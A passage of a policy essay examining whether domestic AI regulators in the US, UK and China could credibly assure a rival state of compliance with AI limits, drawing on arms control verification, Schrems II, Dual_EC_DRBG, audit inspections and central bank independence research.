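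The American officials most independent of the president work for the states. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, lets state bodies check companies' risk disclosures. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that it inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Voters in all three states elect the attorney general, whom the president cannot remove. The Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

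The FRONTIER Act would override much of this. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary names all three state laws as targets. State attorneys general could still ask to receive reports and could sue over violations of the federal law. But states have no power to inspect a federal project, whichever law applies.

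In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services and is the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It has more power over developers than any of the American bodies, since it can demand security assessments and order companies to suspend a service, but it has no independence from the executive. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in China, so a model that a laboratory or the army trains for its own use falls outside them.

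The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, represents Chinese AI safety work abroad. It is a network of universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes, with no power to inspect anyone. Its researchers may be useful contacts for foreign scientists, but a report from the association that found no violations would be weak evidence of compliance unless the government gave it access.

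| Body | Who can replace its leaders | Who pays | Access | What outsiders can read | Power to stop work | Adverse findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department | Federal government | By agreement with companies | Evaluations it chooses to release | None | Some, including on Chinese models |
| Licensed verifiers (US bills) | Their owners, but Commerce can revoke the licence | The developer | Legal right to records, staff and systems | Redacted reports | None; they refer cases to officials | None yet |
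| FINRA-style body (US proposal) | Undecided | Industry | Voluntary at first | Undecided | Undecided | None yet |
| State enforcers (California, New York, Illinois) | Mainly voters | State governments | Company disclosures and incident reports | Published company frameworks, court cases | Through the courts | Against companies only |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Ministers and senior officials | National government | By agreement with companies | Selected test results | None | Against companies |
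| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Party and state leaders | National government | Can demand assessments of public services | Lists of registered services, some penalties | Yes, for public services | Against companies |
| AI Safety and Development Association (China) | Member institutions and the state | Mainly its members | Whatever developers offer | Research and statements | None | None known |

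None of these bodies has a clear right to inspect its own government's AI work and publish what it finds. The American verifiers would have the best access, and the state enforcers are the most independent of the president, but neither could report on a national project. Most of the bodies exist to deal with dangerous products or careless companies, so their designers had little reason to consider whether a rival state would find the bodies credible.

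### How European judges assessed American oversight

Judges in the European Union have examined much the same question about American surveillance. EU law generally lets companies send personal data abroad only if the data will get protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The European Commission decides whether a country meets this standard, and people can challenge its decisions in court.

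In 2016 the European Commission approved Privacy Shield, an arrangement with the United States. It included an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about American intelligence agencies. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck the arrangement down in Schrems II, a case involving the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems.

The Court found that American surveillance law did not limit data collection to what was strictly necessary. It also examined the ombudsperson's independence. The secretary of state appointed the ombudsperson, who was part of the State Department, and nothing in the Commission's decision showed that the ombudsperson had any particular protection against dismissal or could issue decisions binding on the intelligence agencies. The judges could work all of this out from published documents, without learning how the ombudsperson had handled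 any real complaint.

The American government then designed a replacement. An executive order by President Joe Biden in 2022 and a regulation from the attorney general created the Data Protection Review Court, a tribunal inside the executive branch. The attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government and can dismiss them only for cause. Their decisions bind the intelligence agencies. In 2023 the Commission approved a new data arrangement that relied on this tribunal.

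Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the approval, arguing that the tribunal was not independent of the executive. The EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025. It found that the rules on appointment and dismissal, and the ban on interference by the attorney general and the intelligence agencies, sufficiently protected the tribunal's independence. Latombe appealed to the higher Court of Justice the following month.

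The General Court assessed the situation as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission gave its approval, so later dismissals at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did not affect the outcome. Trump dismissed three members of the board, a separate agency that reviews the tribunal's work, in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum. The Court noted that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend its approval if the protections weaken. The tribunal's own protection is also fragile, because a president could withdraw the executive order behind it.

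These cases are the clearest evidence here that foreigners can accept a domestic body inside another country's executive. The judges looked at how the tribunal's members were appointed and removed and whether its decisions were binding, rather than rejecting it simply because it was American. The United States gained acceptance by improving all three. But the General Court assessed legal independence at one moment in the past, while a rival's officials would also look at recent dismissals.

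The United States and most EU members are also allies, and they have a great deal of trade that depends on data transfers. If the tribunal fails, Europeans lose some privacy and the Commission can withdraw its approval. If China misjudged whether a rival was hiding a training run, the consequences could be far more dangerous and harder to reverse. Beijing would probably demand much stronger evidence than the General Court did.

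Secrecy also limits what the tribunal can tell people who complain. They all receive the same reply, that the judges either found no violation or ordered a remedy. The tribunal may therefore constrain the intelligence agencies, but complainants cannot learn from its reply whether the agencies broke the rules.

### When the project is classified

If the American government moved its largest training runs into a classified programme and gave a team of inspectors full access, Chinese officials would see very little of the inspectors' work, even if it were excellent. The law creating the team might be public, and perhaps the name of its head would be too. The budget could be hidden in secret spending, and the inspectors' findings would be classified, along with any order to stop a run. Nobody outside could tell a team that had found no violations from one that had found several and reported them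 only to the president.

The American bills would not fill this gap. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, which is what the verifiers assess. It requires a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so a government laboratory that sells nothing would not need one. A company working for the government could meet that threshold, but it could delay publishing its report on a model deployed under national security restrictions.

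Secrecy can also spread beyond work that is formally classified. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing companies' frontier models. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nguyen and colleagues warn that national security restrictions tend to expand when nobody defines them in advance. They propose three levels of disclosure for an AI evaluation body: public ratings, confidential findings for developers, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

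A similar system could help a classified regulator. The law might require the head of the inspection team to publish a signed verdict every six months, stating only whether the project had kept to the training limit. Unlike the standard reply to European complainants, this verdict could be negative, so a positive one would carry some information. A missing verdict would be a warning. To hide a violation, the government would need the inspector to sign a false statement, and some people who would obey an order to stay silent would refuse to sign.

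Chinese officials could not check the verdict against the inspectors' evidence, and the president could replace an inspector who refused to sign. If secrecy left them 90 per cent sure that the government controlled the verdict, a clean one would raise their confidence in its compliance only from 70 to 72 per cent, even if inspectors free of government control would miss just one violation in ten.

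## The argument that a rival will treat any domestic body as its government

In the last example, an inspector's signed verdict raised Chinese officials' confidence by only two percentage points. Some people would call even that too generous. Their argument goes like this:

1. A government can override its own regulator when it thinks national security is at stake.
2. Foreigners cannot tell whether it has.
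3. The stakes are high enough that a rival will assume the worst.
4. A clean report from a domestic regulator therefore adds nothing to the rival's confidence.

Soviet negotiators made a version of this argument in the 1960s, when they objected to letting Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, inspect the Community's own members. Chinese and American writers now apply it to AI, usually to each other's institutions.

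### Who holds this view now

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, writes that Beijing sees an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Dong complains that outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer assessed its own model or worked with an outside institution, and thinks that access to advanced American models depends more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records. But Dong accepts that a Chinese safety pledge without outside verification gives Washington little reassurance either. As a technical remedy, Dong proposes tests that third parties can repeat and records of a model's actions that its developer cannot secretly alter.

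This complaint is about companies and export policy more than White House control of regulators. Still, an official in Beijing who agreed with it would probably give an American regulator's report little weight.

The American sceptics Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect that the rule of law would make the United States obey an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China did. They rely mainly on China's record with trade agreements and on past German and Soviet cheating. They also doubt that inspectors could verify an AI agreement, because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes without any visible change. They are therefore arguing against any AI treaty, and they give no reason to prefer foreign inspectors to domestic ones.

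McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, likewise predict that safety agreements will never bind illiberal states. They argue that monitoring would require access to models, data and code that competing states are unlikely to grant. All four American writers treat American law as a real constraint on the American government, though a Chinese official who has read *Trump v. Slaughter* might doubt that it is.

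Others make milder versions of this argument. Nguyen, in *Assuring Intelligence*, argues that Chinese state certification helps companies sell AI at home but does not persuade buyers in Europe or allied countries, who trust independent institutions more. This is a claim about markets, where a buyer can usually recover from a mistake. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that the EU, the United States and China all have oversight arrangements in which developers report on themselves, and concludes that these do not replace outside verification. It finds checks built into computing hardware most attractive where the parties cannot agree on any outside auditor.

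### What arms agreements relied on

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear and biological weapons, and their treaties show what they would accept in place of trust. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, one on missile defences and one on long-range missiles. According to a State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, negotiators looked for limits that each side could check without entering the other's territory. They limited launchers for land-based missiles, such as silos. Satellites could count these, so neither government had to believe a report by the other's officials. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

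Satellites worked well for detecting large objects. In 1983, American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow it. Soviet officials said it tracked spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989.

Verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required more than satellites, which could not see inside a factory. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had produced the banned SS-20 and was still producing the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked very similar from the outside. As *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains, American negotiators insisted on stationing inspectors permanently at such plants to check what came out. Soviet inspectors were similarly stationed at Magna, Utah. The Federation of American Scientists reports that American teams also made 452 shorter inspections, and that the United States escorted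 270 foreign teams around its sites at home and in western Europe.

Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Britain's draft had included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Satellites were little help, because a weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant. The Convention left each government to take whatever measures it needed to prevent biological weapons on its own territory. A state that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

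Of these agreements, the Convention came closest to relying on domestic enforcement, and the Soviet Union violated it from the day it took effect in 1975. This is a serious warning for an AI agreement, but it doesn't show that an independent regulator would have failed, because the Soviet Union had none, and the United States had not asked it to create one.

Rivals who insist on outside checks may also end up with none. Inspections under the missile treaty ended on schedule in 2001, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention still had no inspectors in September 2025, when Trump proposed using AI to verify it.

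### How governments get round their own experts

The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some, and Biopreparat, a new and supposedly civilian organisation, ran others. The health ministry would have been an obvious choice to regulate dangerous germs, but it was part of the programme.

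Mikhail Gorbachev knew that the programme existed and repeatedly denied it, although American and British leaders and officials pressed him and his foreign minister to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Soviet military officials were meanwhile lying to him about other matters, so even an honest Soviet leader could not have vouched for everything the military did.

A dictatorship without independent agencies is an easy case for the sceptics, so an American example is more useful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes encryption standards and houses the AI testers at CAISI. In 2006 it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of producing random numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed the method.

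Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG calculated them from two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the NSA supplied the points. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, an eavesdropper could predict all the output that followed. Shumow and Ferguson could not tell whether the NSA had the number.

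In September 2013 The New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had created the weakness on purpose. Within days NIST told people to stop using the method, which it later withdrew. Records NIST released afterwards suggest that the NSA had not needed to give it an order. In 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked where one of the points came from, and a contractor working on the standard replied that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly, but NIST went ahead anyway. Outside experts who reviewed the affair told NIST to hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA.

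Stronger protection against dismissal would probably not have prevented this, because NIST's main weakness was that it knew less than the NSA. An AI regulator could have the same weakness. If its inspectors needed the national project's engineers to explain what the chips were doing, the government could mislead them without threatening anybody's job.

The best reply is that a government in an open country will struggle to keep this kind of interference secret. Researchers published the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG a year after NIST approved it, and the leak came six years later. The Soviet programme was much larger, yet Western governments had no inside account of it until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The risk of eventual exposure may deter some governments from overriding a regulator. But a secret training run takes months, so exposure seven years later would come far too late for a rival.

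### What foreigners can tell

In April and May 1979 more than 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military microbiology laboratory. In March 1980 Soviet officials told the American embassy that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. The American government believed that anthrax spores had escaped from the laboratory, which would have pointed to a violation of the Convention.

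In April 1988 three Soviet physicians who had worked on the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak toured the United States to present their account of it. One of them, P. N. Burgasov, was a deputy health minister. They spoke to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*.

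The physicians described 96 patients and gave the number who had arrived at hospital each day. They said 79 had intestinal anthrax, of whom 64 died, and the other 17 had a milder form affecting the skin. They traced the outbreak to a 29-ton batch of contaminated bone meal that farmers had fed to their animals, and showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on the outbreak in 1980, found the account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks, but the government continued to reject it.

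The government was right. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and a team of researchers investigated in the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team interviewed families, read gravestones and obtained a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. They then worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*).

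Sixty of the 66 fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip from Monday 2 April. Between that morning and the first recorded illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. Russian pathologists' autopsy evidence also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

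Local health officials in Sverdlovsk spent months seizing and testing meat even though they did not believe the tainted-meat explanation. "We all understood that this was utter nonsense," one of them, named Romanenko, recalled decades later, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*.

Sverdlovsk is strong evidence that foreigners can fail to recognise a false report. Several of the qualified scientists who heard the account in person and questioned the physicians still found it plausible. But in one respect the case favours detailed reports. The physicians had said that almost a third of the patients with intestinal anthrax worked at one ceramics factory in the south of the city, which turned out to be downwind of the laboratory. A bare statement that the Soviet Union had complied would have given later investigators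 no such detail to check.

Suspicion could also mislead. In the early 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins, known as yellow rain, in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots in many samples were bee droppings. American officials distrusted Soviet denials in both cases, but had good grounds for the accusation in only one.

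A government that has done nothing wrong can find it very hard to prove that. For another encryption standard, which NIST adopted in 2000, the NSA supplied numbers called seeds. A fixed procedure turned each seed into a mathematical curve, and much of the internet came to rely on these curves. The NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. Some cryptographers worried that it had tried one seed after another until it found a curve that only it could break. An NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people spent years trying to guess it.

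The employee was mistaken. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its AI models had found the answer in less than half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, which makes a hidden weakness much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. The suspicion had lasted for most of 26 years, and a calculation that others could repeat did far more to reduce it than assurances from NIST or the NSA could.

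Rivals may also see government control where there is none. The political scientist Robert Jervis suggested in 1968 that states tend to see each other as more centralised and coordinated than they are, partly because they observe a rival's final policy and not the arguments behind it. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders. Chinese officials might similarly think a quarrel between an American regulator and the White House was staged.

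Jervis offered this as a hypothesis with historical examples and did not measure how common the mistake was. Some of his examples instead support a rival's suspicion. Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors so that the ambassadors would deceive foreign governments more effectively. A government could mislead an honest AI regulator in the same way.

If Jervis was right, a good regulator's report will probably persuade a rival less than it should. A government can reduce the problem by publishing disagreements as they happen, but it can't make a suspicious reader believe they are real.

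### Whether rivals assume the worst

The Soviet Union also had to judge a rival's promise after President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The United States destroyed its weapons over the next few years and let American and foreign journalists watch. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. He later complained of the visit's "superficiality", according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same.

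American agencies had given Soviet officials a reason for doubt. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

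It is unclear how much harm this did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their history of the Soviet programme that the false information may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the false information had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. Both could be true, since without it the Soviet Union might still have violated the Convention but produced less anthrax.

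Some Soviet officials probably did not believe that the American biological weapons programme was continuing. Zilinskas thinks that senior people in the KGB and military intelligence must have known it had ended, because they saw the raw intelligence. They did not necessarily pass that intelligence on. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biologist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted to modernise Soviet biology and probably concluded that citing a foreign threat was the quickest way to get the money for it. Several former weapons scientists said that he had little personal interest in the weapons.

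A regulator's report could be dismissed in the same way. Chinese officials who wanted more money for AI would have a reason to call an American report worthless, whatever they privately thought of it, and American officials who wanted more money would have the same reason to reject a Chinese one. The report might then have no effect on policy, even if it was good evidence.

Archival research suggests that leaders are not always as suspicious of rivals as the sceptics' argument assumes. In a 2013 study, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with the Carter and Reagan administrations' judgements of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on their own impressions of the people they met, while intelligence services paid most attention to weapons and other military capabilities.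 Private meetings with Gorbachev helped to change Reagan's view of Soviet intentions, but his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never changed his own.

A compliance report would appeal to neither leaders nor analysts. Leaders in Yarhi-Milo's cases preferred vivid, personal information to dry technical evidence, and analysts who once counted missiles would probably rather count chips and data centres. A report might therefore have little influence even on a rival that was not assuming the worst. But Yarhi-Milo studied how officials judge an adversary's long-term aims, and officials may pay closer attention to evidence about a specific rule.

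Acting on suspicion also has drawbacks, which affect how far people go. In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, designed mainly for small devices, and later asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. Experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other countries objected, partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG. The responsible ISO committee rejected the ciphers in 2018, although nobody had shown that they contained a hidden weakness. Another ISO committee accepted them later that year for use in radio tags.

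Many of the objectors came from countries friendly to the United States, so distrust of the NSA extended well beyond its rivals. But they could refuse easily because they had other ciphers. The curves with the unexplained seeds stayed in wide use throughout the years of suspicion, when replacing them would have been expensive and nobody had found a weakness. A state may also find it hard to reject a rival's regulator if the alternative is no agreement. It might then accept the regulator's report, even though it would refuse the same report if the rival were willing to admit foreign inspectors.

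### Whether a clean report counts for nothing

The United States and China have already disagreed over this question in accounting. A 2002 American law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including foreign firms. China refused to let the board inspect firms on its territory, citing sovereignty and state secrets, and wanted the United States to rely more on Chinese supervision. The board would not accept this as a substitute for its own inspections.

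For almost two decades the dispute had few consequences, and hundreds of Chinese companies sold shares in New York with auditors that no American had inspected. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed there, admitted it had invented hundreds of millions of dollars of sales. Congress then passed a law to remove companies from American exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row, and later shortened the period to two years.

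In August 2022 the Chinese authorities agreed to let the Americans choose which audits to inspect and see the complete working papers. More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining eight audits by two large firms. They found serious deficiencies in seven. The deficiencies didn't mean the companies' accounts were false, and the board said high deficiency rates were common in first inspections. But the inspectors had found problems that American investors could not have learned about from China's assurances.

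The dispute partly supports the sceptics. The United States wanted its own inspectors and got them, but it could threaten to remove companies from the New York Stock Exchange. That threat would be hard to copy in an AI agreement, because removal matters much less to a military laboratory than to a company that needs investors.

American rules do, however, allow the board to rely on another country's inspections, to a degree that depends on how independent and rigorous that country's system is. The board considers who runs and pays for the system, how open it is and what it has done in the past. The United States could therefore give other national regulators some weight, even though it refused to rely on Chinese supervision.

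In September 2024 Chinese authorities fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan and suspended it for six months over its audits of Evergrande, a property developer that had collapsed. An American official could give this penalty more weight than a clean report, because it embarrassed an important firm and exposed years of weak auditing. A sceptic might answer that Beijing was happy to punish a foreign brand. In July 2025 Erica Williams, the head of America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, resigned at the request of the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, so Chinese officials could reasonably question how independent the board is.

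The sceptics' strongest premise is that governments can override their regulators. This is true of democracies as well as dictatorships, and a government may not even need to give an order. The claim that foreigners cannot detect interference is right for the period that matters most, since proof often arrives years later and depends on a leak, a defector or evidence that somebody failed to destroy. The claim that rivals assume the worst is much weaker. Some officials do, but others trust too easily, pretend to be suspicious or accept a risk because refusing it would leave them worse off.

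These premises show that a clean report may count for too little, not that it counts for nothing. It would count for nothing only if the rival were certain that a cheating government would always get one. Suppose Chinese officials are 70 per cent confident that the United States is complying, need to be 90 per cent confident, and believe that an American regulator free of government control would miss one violation in ten. A clean report would be enough only if they put the chance of government control below about 18 per cent. After Dual_EC_DRBG and Trump v. Slaughter, they would have little reason to put it that low for a secret American project, and American officials would have even less reason to do so for a Chinese one.

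## The argument that visible domestic oversight builds trust abroad

People who think domestic oversight can build trust abroad accept that a government can control its regulator. But they argue that in an open country somebody usually notices when this happens, so a foreign government that has watched for years and seen no sign of control can consider it less likely. The argument depends on the press, the courts and opposition parties as much as on the regulator.

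### How openness could make a report more credible

A regulator increases the number of people who know what a project is doing and could expose it. Suppose 20 inspectors would recognise a violation, and each has a 1-in-200 chance of making it public in a given year. If they decide independently, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one will do so that year. With 200 inspectors, the chance is 63 per cent. Real inspectors would not decide independently, because they are subject to the same secrecy laws and often share loyalties. A government planning to cheat would also let in as few inspectors as it could, and those inspectors would know that people who reveal secrets can be punished. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave photographs of it to The Sunday Times. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

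Outsiders can sometimes see political interference as it happens. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it published weak employment figures, which he claimed without evidence were rigged. Foreign investors found out as quickly as Americans did. If the head of an AI regulator were dismissed in the same way, Chinese officials would know to distrust its next report that found no violations. A government that wants a rival to believe its regulator therefore has a reason not to interfere with it.

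When a programme is secret, outsiders may not learn until much later that officials constrained it. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that a secret NSA surveillance programme was lawful. He and several other senior officials were ready to resign, and President George W. Bush agreed to change the programme. Nobody had to resign, so a foreign state watching for resignations would have learned nothing at the time. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, and Comey described the dispute to Congress in May 2007.

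A government may also lose support at home for breaking a public promise. *Political System Transparency and Monetary Commitment Regimes* (Broz 2002) cites the economist Richard Cooper's finding that abandoning a promised fixed exchange rate roughly doubled the chance that a government would fall. But everybody can see a devaluation, while a secret training run does the government no political harm until somebody exposes it. An opposition party might also have little interest in exposing cheating if it would rather attack the government for holding AI back.

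A rival can compare published records with its own intelligence. Suppose an American report lists ten facts about data centres, such as their power use and the dates of large training runs. Chinese intelligence can check two of the ten, and the American government does not know which two. If the government falsifies one fact, Chinese officials have a 20 per cent chance of noticing, and if it falsifies three, the chance rises to 53 per cent.

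A government could still describe every declared site accurately and leave out a secret one. Records help rule this out only if the rival can check their total against its own estimate, such as an estimate of all the advanced chips the country has bought.

### Whether democracies make more credible threats

Political scientists have tested a similar idea on military threats. Schultz argued that opposition parties make a government's threats more believable. They want to win the next election, so they have a reason to speak up if the country is unwilling to fight. A government that expects this will bluff less often. If the opposition supports the threat, the foreign state learns that the country is united. An opposition party could also make a clean compliance report more believable to a rival, if its members had seen the evidence and endorsed the report even though they would have liked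 to discredit it.

Schultz studied 1,654 disputes that began with a military threat, a show of force or an attack, and recorded whether the target responded with a military move of its own. After allowing for the two states' power, borders and alliances, and for the subject of the dispute, he found that targets were almost 25 per cent less likely to respond this way if the initiator was a democracy. Becoming a democracy lowered the chance of a military response about as much as becoming a major power did.

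This result excludes disputes during the two world wars. Including them made the effect smaller and no longer statistically significant. Schultz also compared democracies with other states and did not measure the strength of opposition parties, so the cause could be a free press, elections or something else democracies share.

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found the evidence that democracies make more credible threats to be weak. The usual collections of disputes contain few successful threats by democracies, and many of the disputes involve no threat at all. A navy that seizes a foreign fishing boat may not be demanding anything, and a target that does not respond with force may have ignored the other side rather than believed a threat. When Downes and Sechser instead examined about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state made a demand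 of another and threatened force, democracies were no more successful than other states.

Their objection is serious because their data come closer to what the theory is about. Potter and Baum offer a possible reason for the mixed results. In data on 35 years of disputes, they found that a democracy's threats gain credibility only if it has both a robust opposition and news media that reach most voters. With only one of these, voters may never hear about a leader's mistake. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it published its findings in technical reports that few people read.

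Even the favourable studies concern public threats by governments, and everyone can see whether a government carries those out. So the studies give little reason to think that voters or opposition parties would discover a secret training run.

### Whether people believe an independent central bank

Central banks are a closer parallel. A government that wants low inflation can hand control of the money supply to an independent central bank, but it may later be tempted to press the bank to cut interest rates before an election. The public has to judge whether the bank is really independent without seeing its dealings with ministers.

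Broz expected a central bank's legal independence to work only in open political systems. In the United States, banks, pensioners and bondholders all lose from inflation, so they have a reason to watch for pressure on the Federal Reserve. The financial press reports on that pressure, and politicians can use the reports. President Richard Nixon's campaign against Arthur Burns, who chaired the Fed in the 1970s, became public and embarrassed the White House. In a closed country, a minister can threaten to change the law without anyone outside hearing about it.

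To test this, Broz compared 69 countries between 1973 and 1989, using a score for the legal independence of each central bank and a democracy scale from −10 to 10. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in countries that scored above about eight for democracy, and even there the effect was modest. In countries with few civil liberties, greater legal independence was associated with higher inflation, though this estimate is very uncertain. Broz suggests that the least credible governments may try hardest to advertise their central bank's independence. A rival state could be similarly suspicious of an impressive new AI regulator in a closed country.

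*Price Stability and Central Bank Independence* (Bodea and Hicks, 2015) used better data than earlier research, with yearly figures for 78 countries from 1973 to 2008. It separated two effects of independence, that the bank prints less money and that people expect lower inflation. The first resembles a regulator constraining its own government, and the second resembles a regulator informing a rival. The effect on printing money depended on a country's political institutions, as Broz's argument would predict. The study also found an effect on expected inflation.

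*More Effective Than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez 2019) studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that central bank independence was associated with lower inflation even in autocracies. Moving from low to high legal independence reduced inflation by about 1 percentage point in an autocracy and about 6 in a full democracy. Broz's stronger claim, that independence works only in open countries, therefore looks wrong, though openness still seems to make a large difference.

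Foreigners also pay attention to these institutions. Bodea and Hicks (2018), in *Sovereign credit ratings and central banks*, argue that credit rating agencies use the quality of a central bank's governance as a shortcut when they cannot tell where a country is heading. Chahine, Mc Cahery and Pudschedl (2025), in *The role of central bank independence and transparency in mitigating asymmetric information*, studied government bonds issued between 1973 and 2018 and found that countries with more independent and more transparent central banks paid lower interest. This is better evidence than an opinion survey because lenders lose money if they misjudge a country, although such countries may also be safer borrowers for other reasons.

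But a lender can charge more for a doubtful loan or spread its money across many countries, and China could do neither with an American promise on AI. Inflation shows up in shop prices, usually within a year or two, so people eventually learn whether a central bank gave in to political pressure, whereas a successful secret training run might never be discovered. Broz adds that people inside a country are likely to be better than foreigners at noticing private pressure on a central bank, because they know the local politics. Chinese diplomats can read the Washington newspapers, but a journalist there may hear that a regulator is in trouble months before printing it.

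### American seismometers at a Soviet test site

In 1986 a private American organisation began monitoring the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the year before and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify a ban. It also said the Soviet Union had probably broken an existing 150-kiloton limit on underground explosions.

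The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that often sued the American government, offered to show that verification was possible. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow on 28 May 1986, according to a Russian history of the project by Амрамина and Пилипенко. The Americans would set up three seismic stations near the test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists would set up stations near the American site in Nevada. Cochran, an NRDC nuclear physicist who had negotiated the agreement, wrote in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that the aim was to demonstrate seismic monitoring from inside the country being checked.

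Researchers from three American universities had the first station running by 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. All three stations were to be within 125 miles of the test site. The permanent stations' seismometers sat in boreholes 300 feet deep and were designed to detect an explosion of only a few tons at the site. In September 1987 fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region to measure how well the stations worked.

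The Academy was not independent of the Soviet government. In a decree, the Communist Party ordered it to assemble a team and put its vice-president, Yevgeny Velikhov, in charge. The party also ordered its own propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in Pravda and a television report from one of the monitoring stations. Velikhov nevertheless presented the project in Moscow as part of a private joint effort, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

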